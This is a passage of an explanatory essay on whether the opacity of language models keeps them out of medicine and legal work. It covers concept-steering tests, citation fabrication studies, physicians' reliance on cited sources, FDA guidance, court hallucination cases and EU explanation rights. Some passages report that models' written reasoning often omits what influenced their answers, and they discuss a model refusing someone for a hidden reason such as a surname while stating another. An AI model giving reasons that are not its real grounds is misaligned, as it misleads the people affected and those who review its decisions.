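A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. Steerling's concepts do affect the output, because they are part of the sum. But an earlier layer could make the decision and pass it on through a concept whose label describes something else. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, called concept leakage, and give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about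 gender.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the concepts could correct medical errors. They gave Steerling 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Steerling detected 51 of the hazards, while Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model of similar size, detected 65.

They then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard, using the 132 hazard cases that a physician had written:

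| | Missed hazards now noticed (of 85) | Noticed hazards now missed (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts turned off | 17 | 25 |
| Random concepts turned off | 26 | 29 |

The difference between hazard concepts and random ones wasn't statistically significant. Turning hazard concepts off also worked best of the five strengths tested, although it should have made hazards harder to notice. The changes probably just disrupted the model enough to change some of its answers.

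The researchers tested control, not tracing, so this result doesn't show that the reported contributions are wrong. They also describe the concepts as medical, but only about 8% of them are, so the library may lack the concepts this task needs. Still, a doctor who saw "drug interactions" listed as a cause of Steerling's advice couldn't assume that adjusting this concept would correct a mistake.

### Use in frontier models

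No frontier model is publicly known to use any of these designs, although developers disclose little about how their models work. Steerling is by far the largest of the models described here. The models that look up facts have at most a few hundred million parameters, and Khalifa and colleagues tested theirs only on invented biographies. Frontier models can search the web, but they can still answer from knowledge stored in their parameters.

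## Does opacity keep language models out of medicine?

Medical researchers often cite untraceable answers as one reason clinics don't use language models more. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, for example, argues that invented facts and inaccurate citations limit clinical use and make it harder to certify models as medical products. This argument combines two problems, inventing facts and giving answers that can't be traced, and a model could have either one without the other.

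Most US physicians now use some form of AI anyway. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81% said they used it in their practice, up from 38% in 2023 (AMA, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 2026). TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* (2026) gives a lower figure for the survey, 72%.

These figures cover all kinds of AI, so they don't show how many physicians use language models. But the most common uses are writing clinical notes and summarising research, which are typical jobs for a language model. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026) reports that 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in the previous survey. Checking whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen is this kind of task. Opacity evidently hasn't kept AI out of this work, though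 it may limit how far physicians rely on the answers.

### Other reasons for caution

The Texas Medical Association's *AI Use Among Physicians Has Doubled, AMA Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 86% of physicians consider data privacy important for wider adoption of AI. Nearly nine in ten worry that doctors will lose skills, according to the trade outlet DOTmed. In an earlier survey, described in the AMA's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, physicians chose more oversight as the regulatory change that would most increase their confidence in AI. The AMA also raised liability as a concern.

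To separate these concerns from opacity, suppose a hospital had a perfect trace of every answer. Much would stay the same:

- Privacy: the hospital might still be sending patients' records to an outside company.
- Liability: a trace could show that bad advice came from an outdated leaflet, but a court would still have to decide whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer was responsible.
- Integration: the model couldn't warn about warfarin if the hospital's software didn't give it the patient's current list of drugs.
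- Error: the model could still be wrong, although a trace might help a doctor notice.

Only the last of these overlaps much with opacity. A physician who asks for proof that a tool is safe may partly be worried that its answers are hard to check, so the surveys can't fully separate concerns about safety from concerns about opacity. Better evidence would come from hospitals that considered a particular language model, rejected it and recorded why.

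### What US law requires

US law does link traceability to regulation. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software that helps clinicians make decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. The statute, which GovInfo publishes, sets four conditions for this exemption:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
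- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so software that answers a patient's question about ibuprofen can't qualify, however good its explanations are. A drug-interaction checker for pharmacists can qualify, and the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, includes such checkers among the examples in its January 2026 guidance. The FDA says they should link directly to a trusted, up-to-date source such as the drug's official labelling.

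The guidance explains what the FDA expects a professional to be able to review. The software or its labelling should identify the patient information the software needs and describe in plain language how developers built and tested it, including the data they relied on and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also point out relevant facts and gaps, such as a missing test result. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways.

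One of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the agency's test partly because the doctor can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation. Another, which ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, fails because it doesn't provide the full reports of those studies or identify the ones that best match the patient.

In the terms used earlier, the depression example requires support, since the doctor has to be able to read the evidence for a recommendation. The mammogram example requires some information about influence as well. Neither requires a map of the software's internal computation. A language model could supply parts of this basis:

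| What the FDA recommends showing | What could supply it for a language model |
|---|---|
| The guidelines, studies or labelling behind the advice | Retrieved documents with citations, though the model may not have used them |
| How developers built and tested the software | Ordinary documentation and clinical studies |
| The patient information considered, and any gaps | A list of what the software put in the prompt, which doesn't show what the model used |
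| The variables that most influenced the advice | Deletion tests such as ContextCite, for facts in the prompt only |

Knowledge in the model's weights is the hardest part. If a model recalls the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen from training, the hospital can't identify the documents it learned this from. The software could still link to a drug label that contains the warning. A pharmacist could then judge the advice independently even if the model never used the label, which seems to be the law's purpose. But the guidance also refers to the sources "underlying" a recommendation and the information it is based on. Read literally, that wording excludes a label the software found afterwards. The guidance gives no test for distinguishing such a label from a source the model used.

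The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive tasks to meet the review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendations. A program that warns of sepsis therefore remains a device even if a trace makes every step of its reasoning visible. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that the agency used to consider urgency under the condition about supporting recommendations too, but now considers it only under the review condition.

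Software that fails the review condition remains a medical device, which its developer can still bring to market under the FDA's device rules. Opacity can therefore mean more regulation for a language model, which takes time and money, but it doesn't legally exclude the model from medicine.

### Do the cited sources support the advice?

A doctor can review the basis of an answer only if its sources exist and support it. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues gave models 69 biomedical passages, each missing a reference, and asked them to supply it. Across all the models, 55.4% of responses were fabricated, and 14.9% had the right journal, year and authors. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3% fabricated and 31.8% fully correct. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but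 declined to answer about half the time.

Models that search for their sources mostly avoid this problem, but the sources they cite often don't support everything in their answers. SourceCheckup, an automated system that Wu and colleagues described in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tests for this. It breaks a medical answer into separate statements, opens the cited web pages, and has a language model judge whether they support each statement. Half or more of the responses it tested weren't fully supported. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, this was also true of models that retrieve documents.

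Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested newer models on a stricter version of the task. They gave 14 models sections from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, along with 222 questions that the guidelines could answer. The models had to follow every clinical claim with an exact quotation, so that a doctor could check the claim without opening the guideline. The researchers then checked whether each claim had a quotation, whether the quotation was in the guideline, and whether it supported every detail of the claim. These are the results for five of the models, as a share of all their claims:

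| | Has an exact quotation | Quotation supports at least part of the claim | Quotation supports the whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |

A model might write that adults over 65 with diabetes should take a certain drug daily, but quote a sentence that mentions only diabetes. The quotation is real and relevant, but a doctor can't confirm the age or the dose from it.

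In most cases, the missing support was in the guideline, so the low scores mostly reflect incomplete quoting rather than invented medical claims. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same sections for better quotations, the share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and to 92.7% for GPT-5.4. Developers could use a second program to find the missing quotations. But because it would search after the model had written its answer, the quotations would show that the guideline supports a claim, not that the model relied on that text.

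The test was also easier than real use because a language model wrote the questions from the guidelines, so a good answer was always available. Another language model judged whether the quotations supported the claims. Even a quotation that fully supports a claim may be wrong for the patient. For example, an accurate guideline for adults may be a poor source of advice about a child. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that readers also need to know whether a source is adequate for their situation, which depends on its date, the type of study and the people it covered.

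### Do sources help doctors catch mistakes?

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing doctors the sources for a language model's answer helps them accept good advice and reject bad advice. They used CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

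Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found at least one source supportive, compared with 65.8% when they found none.

The trouble came when CORA was wrong and its sources looked convincing:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
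|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong, CORA was right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician was right, CORA was wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Sources helped physicians catch some errors but made others more persuasive. Physicians almost always resisted wrong advice that seemed unsupported, but they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where the wrong advice seemed supported.

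This doesn't prove that the sources changed the physicians' minds, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random. A physician who found CORA's answer plausible may have been more likely to judge that its sources supported it, despite instructions to keep the two judgements separate. Every physician also saw the answer and sources together, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the sources. The groups in the second row are also small.

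A larger trial did separate advice from explanation, although it tested image software, not a language model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with a visual explanation of what the model had relied on. The difference could be due to chance. The explanations should have revealed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, but clinicians mostly didn't notice or didn't act on it.

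Together, these studies suggest that a more accurate trace wouldn't be enough by itself. If a doctor mistakes a page about the patient's actual disease for proof of a different diagnosis, knowing that the model used that page could make the error more convincing.

### Must a medical tool be understandable?

People who accept all of this evidence still disagree about whether medicine should use opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin opposes using them for such decisions. She argues that an explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, since an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She recommends models that people can read directly. A bleeding-risk score, for instance, might add points for age, previous bleeding and NSAID use, so a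 doctor can see why a patient scored highly.

Rudin also disputes the assumption that readable models are less accurate, particularly when the data consist of a few meaningful variables. This strongly supports using a simple score to predict bleeding. The argument is weaker for open-ended questions about a patient's whole history, because no one has built a readable model that answers them as well as an ordinary language model. Steerling, whose output is a sum of concepts, detected fewer hazards in patient descriptions than an ordinary model of similar size.

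Adding sources to an ordinary model seems to sacrifice less accuracy than replacing it. All five language models that Chanda and colleagues tested were at least about as accurate with CORA's search as without it. GPT-5 rose from 92.7% to 93.0% on existing exam questions and from 77.1% to 80.5% on cases published after its training. But these figures exclude more than half of the questions because CORA hadn't found enough evidence for them. Restricting a tool to trusted sources doesn't guarantee better answers. AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude outperformed two products that draw only on clinical sources. OpenEvidence, which makes one of those products, accuses the researchers of bias and serious errors of method.

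The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view from Rudin. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors accepted these drugs because they helped patients. Some treatments with a convincing theory behind them have turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that doctors should judge an AI system by whether it has proved accurate and reliable, even if nobody can explain its decisions.

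The comparison with drugs has limits. Every aspirin tablet contains the same substance, but a language model may handle one question well and a similar one badly, and its developer may replace it a few months after a trial. London's position partly addresses this, because he wants regulators to restrict systems to the tasks on which they have been tested. That condition is demanding for a language model that will answer almost any medical question, since a trial of its advice on drug interactions wouldn't justify using it to diagnose a rash.

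Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They argue that current explanations can't be trusted for individual decisions and may falsely reassure doctors. A heat map, for example, can highlight part of an X-ray without showing what the model detected there. They recommend thorough testing instead of relying on these explanations. The studies of physicians support their concern, as does the evidence that a model's written reasoning often omits what influenced its answer.

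The case for judging models by results became stronger in October 2026, when Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If anything like this difference held for real patients, refusing to use such a system because it is opaque would mean many missed diagnoses.

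But the study doesn't yet meet London's standard, which requires evidence that a system works in the setting where doctors will use it. Simulated patients have a known diagnosis and complete answers to every question, but a real patient may forget to mention that she stopped taking warfarin. A specialist might also have done better than a generalist on many of the hardest cases.

The study also compared the system with physicians working separately, but US law exempts software only if a professional can review its advice and doesn't mainly rely on it. Review can prevent harm, but can also reduce the system's advantage. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians started with a wrong answer in 171 cases where CORA had the right one, and they didn't adopt CORA's answer in 61 of them.

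## Does opacity keep language models out of legal work?

Lawyers use language models to find cases and draft arguments, and a judge reading a legal argument needs to know whether the cited law supports it. A party to a lawsuit may also offer a model's output as evidence, and before admitting it, the judge needs to know whether the system is reliable. A court or government agency may use a model to help decide a case. Someone who is refused a benefit needs to know the actual reason, so faithfulness matters in itself mainly in official decisions.

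### Errors in legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial legal research tools, two from Thomson Reuters and one from LexisNexis. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which their makers had advertised as a way to avoid invented answers. The researchers registered their 202 questions in advance so they couldn't choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that differs between places or has changed, and 30 asked for simple facts. The other 22 contained a false premise, such as that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from someone's solar panels.

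They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Their example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Category | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | No |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Misgrounded | Yes |
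| Yes, with no citation | Ungrounded | No, but incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Yes |

The three legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did without any documents. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

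*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* and other 2026 papers still cite this study, but its figures describe products from early 2024. LexisNexis released a new version before the researchers finished revising their paper.

Some newer tests cover general-purpose models, so they don't show how often today's commercial research tools make mistakes. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations didn't consistently fall. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), which tested models including OpenAI's o3, 66.9% of references to precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of references to laws.

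### Invented cases and misused cases

A lawyer can detect an invented case by searching for it in a legal database. It is harder to notice that a real case doesn't support the argument. Magesh and colleagues give an example in which Lexis+ AI stated the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, which comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a decision the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool cited a different case that describes *Casey* and that no court had overturned, so the link worked and the case looked valid.

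*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check whether the authority cited for each claim supports it. A case may support a claim in one state but not in another, or may have supported it only until the law changed.

People make this kind of error too, even after a warning. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing cited real cases but contained quotations that didn't exist. When he learned of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

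Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, maintains a database of decisions about hallucinated material in court filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think the total is large. *Commit or Abstain?* describes the cases as still growing, but it cites the running total, which rises even when new cases become rarer.

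*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it can't show how many errors courts miss. Most entries involve fake citations, which are the easiest errors to catch. Misuse of real cases could be becoming more common without affecting the count much.

### Why a checkable citation is enough

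On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on a brief that cited two cases that didn't exist. The lawyer admitted she hadn't checked them properly but said she hadn't used generative AI to write that part. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the court didn't determine where the citations came from. It removed them and the related arguments from the brief, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, and repeated that lawyers must verify the authorities they cite whether or not they use AI.

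Other bodies are writing this duty into their rules. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar requirement in another state's court rules.

The Nebraska court didn't need to know where the citations came from, because a precedent's authority comes from what the earlier court decided. If *Obergefell* supports an argument, it does so whether a model retrieved the case, recalled it from training or guessed its name. The case has to exist and support the argument, and the judge and the opposing lawyer can check both by reading it, even if the model never used it.

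Checking takes time, which reduces the benefit of using a model. It also can't reveal a contrary case that the model left out. Tracing the model's computation wouldn't help much with such omissions, because a trace shows only what the model used. The lawyer has to search for contrary cases separately, and the other side has a strong incentive to do the same.

Opacity doesn't keep language models out of legal research and drafting. By January 2024, at least 41 of the 100 largest US law firms used some form of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues. They describe hallucination as the flaw that holds back adoption. A lawyer can find a hallucination without knowing what caused it.

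### Machine output as evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an expert to show that the expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that were applied reliably. The same test applies to any AI the expert relied on.

Evidence rules have a gap when no expert testifies. According to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

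Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to AI output presented without an expert. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) considered public comments on the proposal in May 2026 and revised the draft. The new version would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof of reliability. The party offering the output would also have to notify the other side.

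Under the committee's draft note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party hasn't shown its method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that the system has a low error rate. London similarly argues that in medicine a good record can make up for the lack of an explanation.

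The note attributes this kind of opacity to a machine that has "developed the ability to program itself". That description fits language models poorly, because their opacity comes from how developers train them.

An error rate would also be hard to establish for many uses of a language model. Researchers can test a facial recognition program on thousands of pairs of photographs because it performs one task and they know the right answers. One question in the draft note is whether a system has been validated in circumstances similar to the case. It is hard to imagine a study that would validate ChatGPT's ability to identify a culprit from a police file in this way. An attribution graph might show which details in the file led to a name, but not how often such details lead to the right person.

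Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing it for comment in 2025. In May 2026, the advisory committee decided not to advance the revised draft until it had consulted technology experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving slowly toward shelving the project.

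Some critics worried that the rule would make it easier to introduce AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that the current rules already allow this, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports.

Bellin instead suggests extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, and using the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. The hearsay rule generally stops a witness from testifying about what another person told them. The committee thinks the present rule probably doesn't apply to AI, since its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

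For now, a lawyer can challenge AI evidence on the grounds that the model is opaque, but no federal rule excludes it simply because nobody can explain how the model produced it.

### Official decisions and their real grounds

Suppose a government agency uses a model to decide whether Charlie, the student in the earlier example, qualifies for a benefit that requires him to live with a parent. The model refuses him and writes that he spends most of the year at university. This may be true and a legally sufficient reason. But suppose the model refused him because of his surname, and approves other students who also live away from home. Charlie would then base his appeal on where he lives, although his surname decided the case.

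A duty to give reasons protects people only if the stated reason is the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US government said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census because it needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court found that the evidence could support the decision to ask the question, but sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed contrived.

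Language models are badly suited to this requirement because, as the hint tests showed, their written reasoning often omits what influenced them. A citation to the benefit rules wouldn't help Charlie either, since the rules could fully support a refusal that the model made for another reason.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on what people can learn about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

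According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling in Case C-203/22 requires the company to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of their personal data were used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be appropriate. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer can see.

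"Actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful, and the suggested explanation is a counterfactual test. An agency could partly meet this requirement for a language model, without access to its internals, by changing Charlie's surname or address, running the model again and comparing the results. However, the test could miss the surname's effect if his address would also have led to a refusal (overdetermination). It also wouldn't show what the model had learned in training that made it treat the surname as a reason.

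An organisation can't necessarily avoid these duties by having an employee approve the result. In an earlier case, SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include those that help judges interpret the law or apply it to a case, and those that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits.

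- Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- Article 86 lets people who are significantly harmed by a decision ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

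None of these articles explicitly requires a map of a model's internal computation. An agency could satisfy a lenient reading of Article 86 without mentioning the surname, by explaining only that a model assessed Charlie's living arrangements and that an official approved the refusal.

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to have kept the original date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are also being postponed, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

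### Do judges give their real reasons?

Human judges may not give their real reasons either. A judge might dislike a defendant, decide against him, and then look for legal arguments to justify the result, perhaps without realizing it. Demanding faithful reasons from a model could therefore look like a double standard.

The usual reply is that lawyers can challenge a judge's view during a hearing, and a higher court can correct the decision on appeal. These checks work well for legal errors but less well for hidden motives. An appeal court normally reviews the written judgment and doesn't question the judge about what led to it, so a well-argued judgment could survive even if it doesn't give the judge's real reasons. People could also have a right to appeal to a human judge against a model's decision.

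Models are easier to test than judges in one respect, because a tester can give a model the same case thousands of times with only the defendant's surname changed, and a judge would remember the case. But one model could decide cases across a whole country, so a hidden bias would affect far more people than one judge's bias. A judge is also personally responsible for a decision in a way that a model isn't.

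Judges can use models without handing over their decisions. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) reports on a panel of three judges who discussed how chambers use generative AI and what judges should never delegate. If a model finds cases and the judge reads them and reaches their own conclusion, the judge can state the real grounds, and the model's opacity matters no more than it does when a lawyer uses the model for research. But if the judge signs a model's draft without thinking the case through, the reasons in the judgment may be neither the judge's nor the model's. Opacity is a strong reason not to let a model decide a case this way, even when its draft is well argued and every citation is correct.
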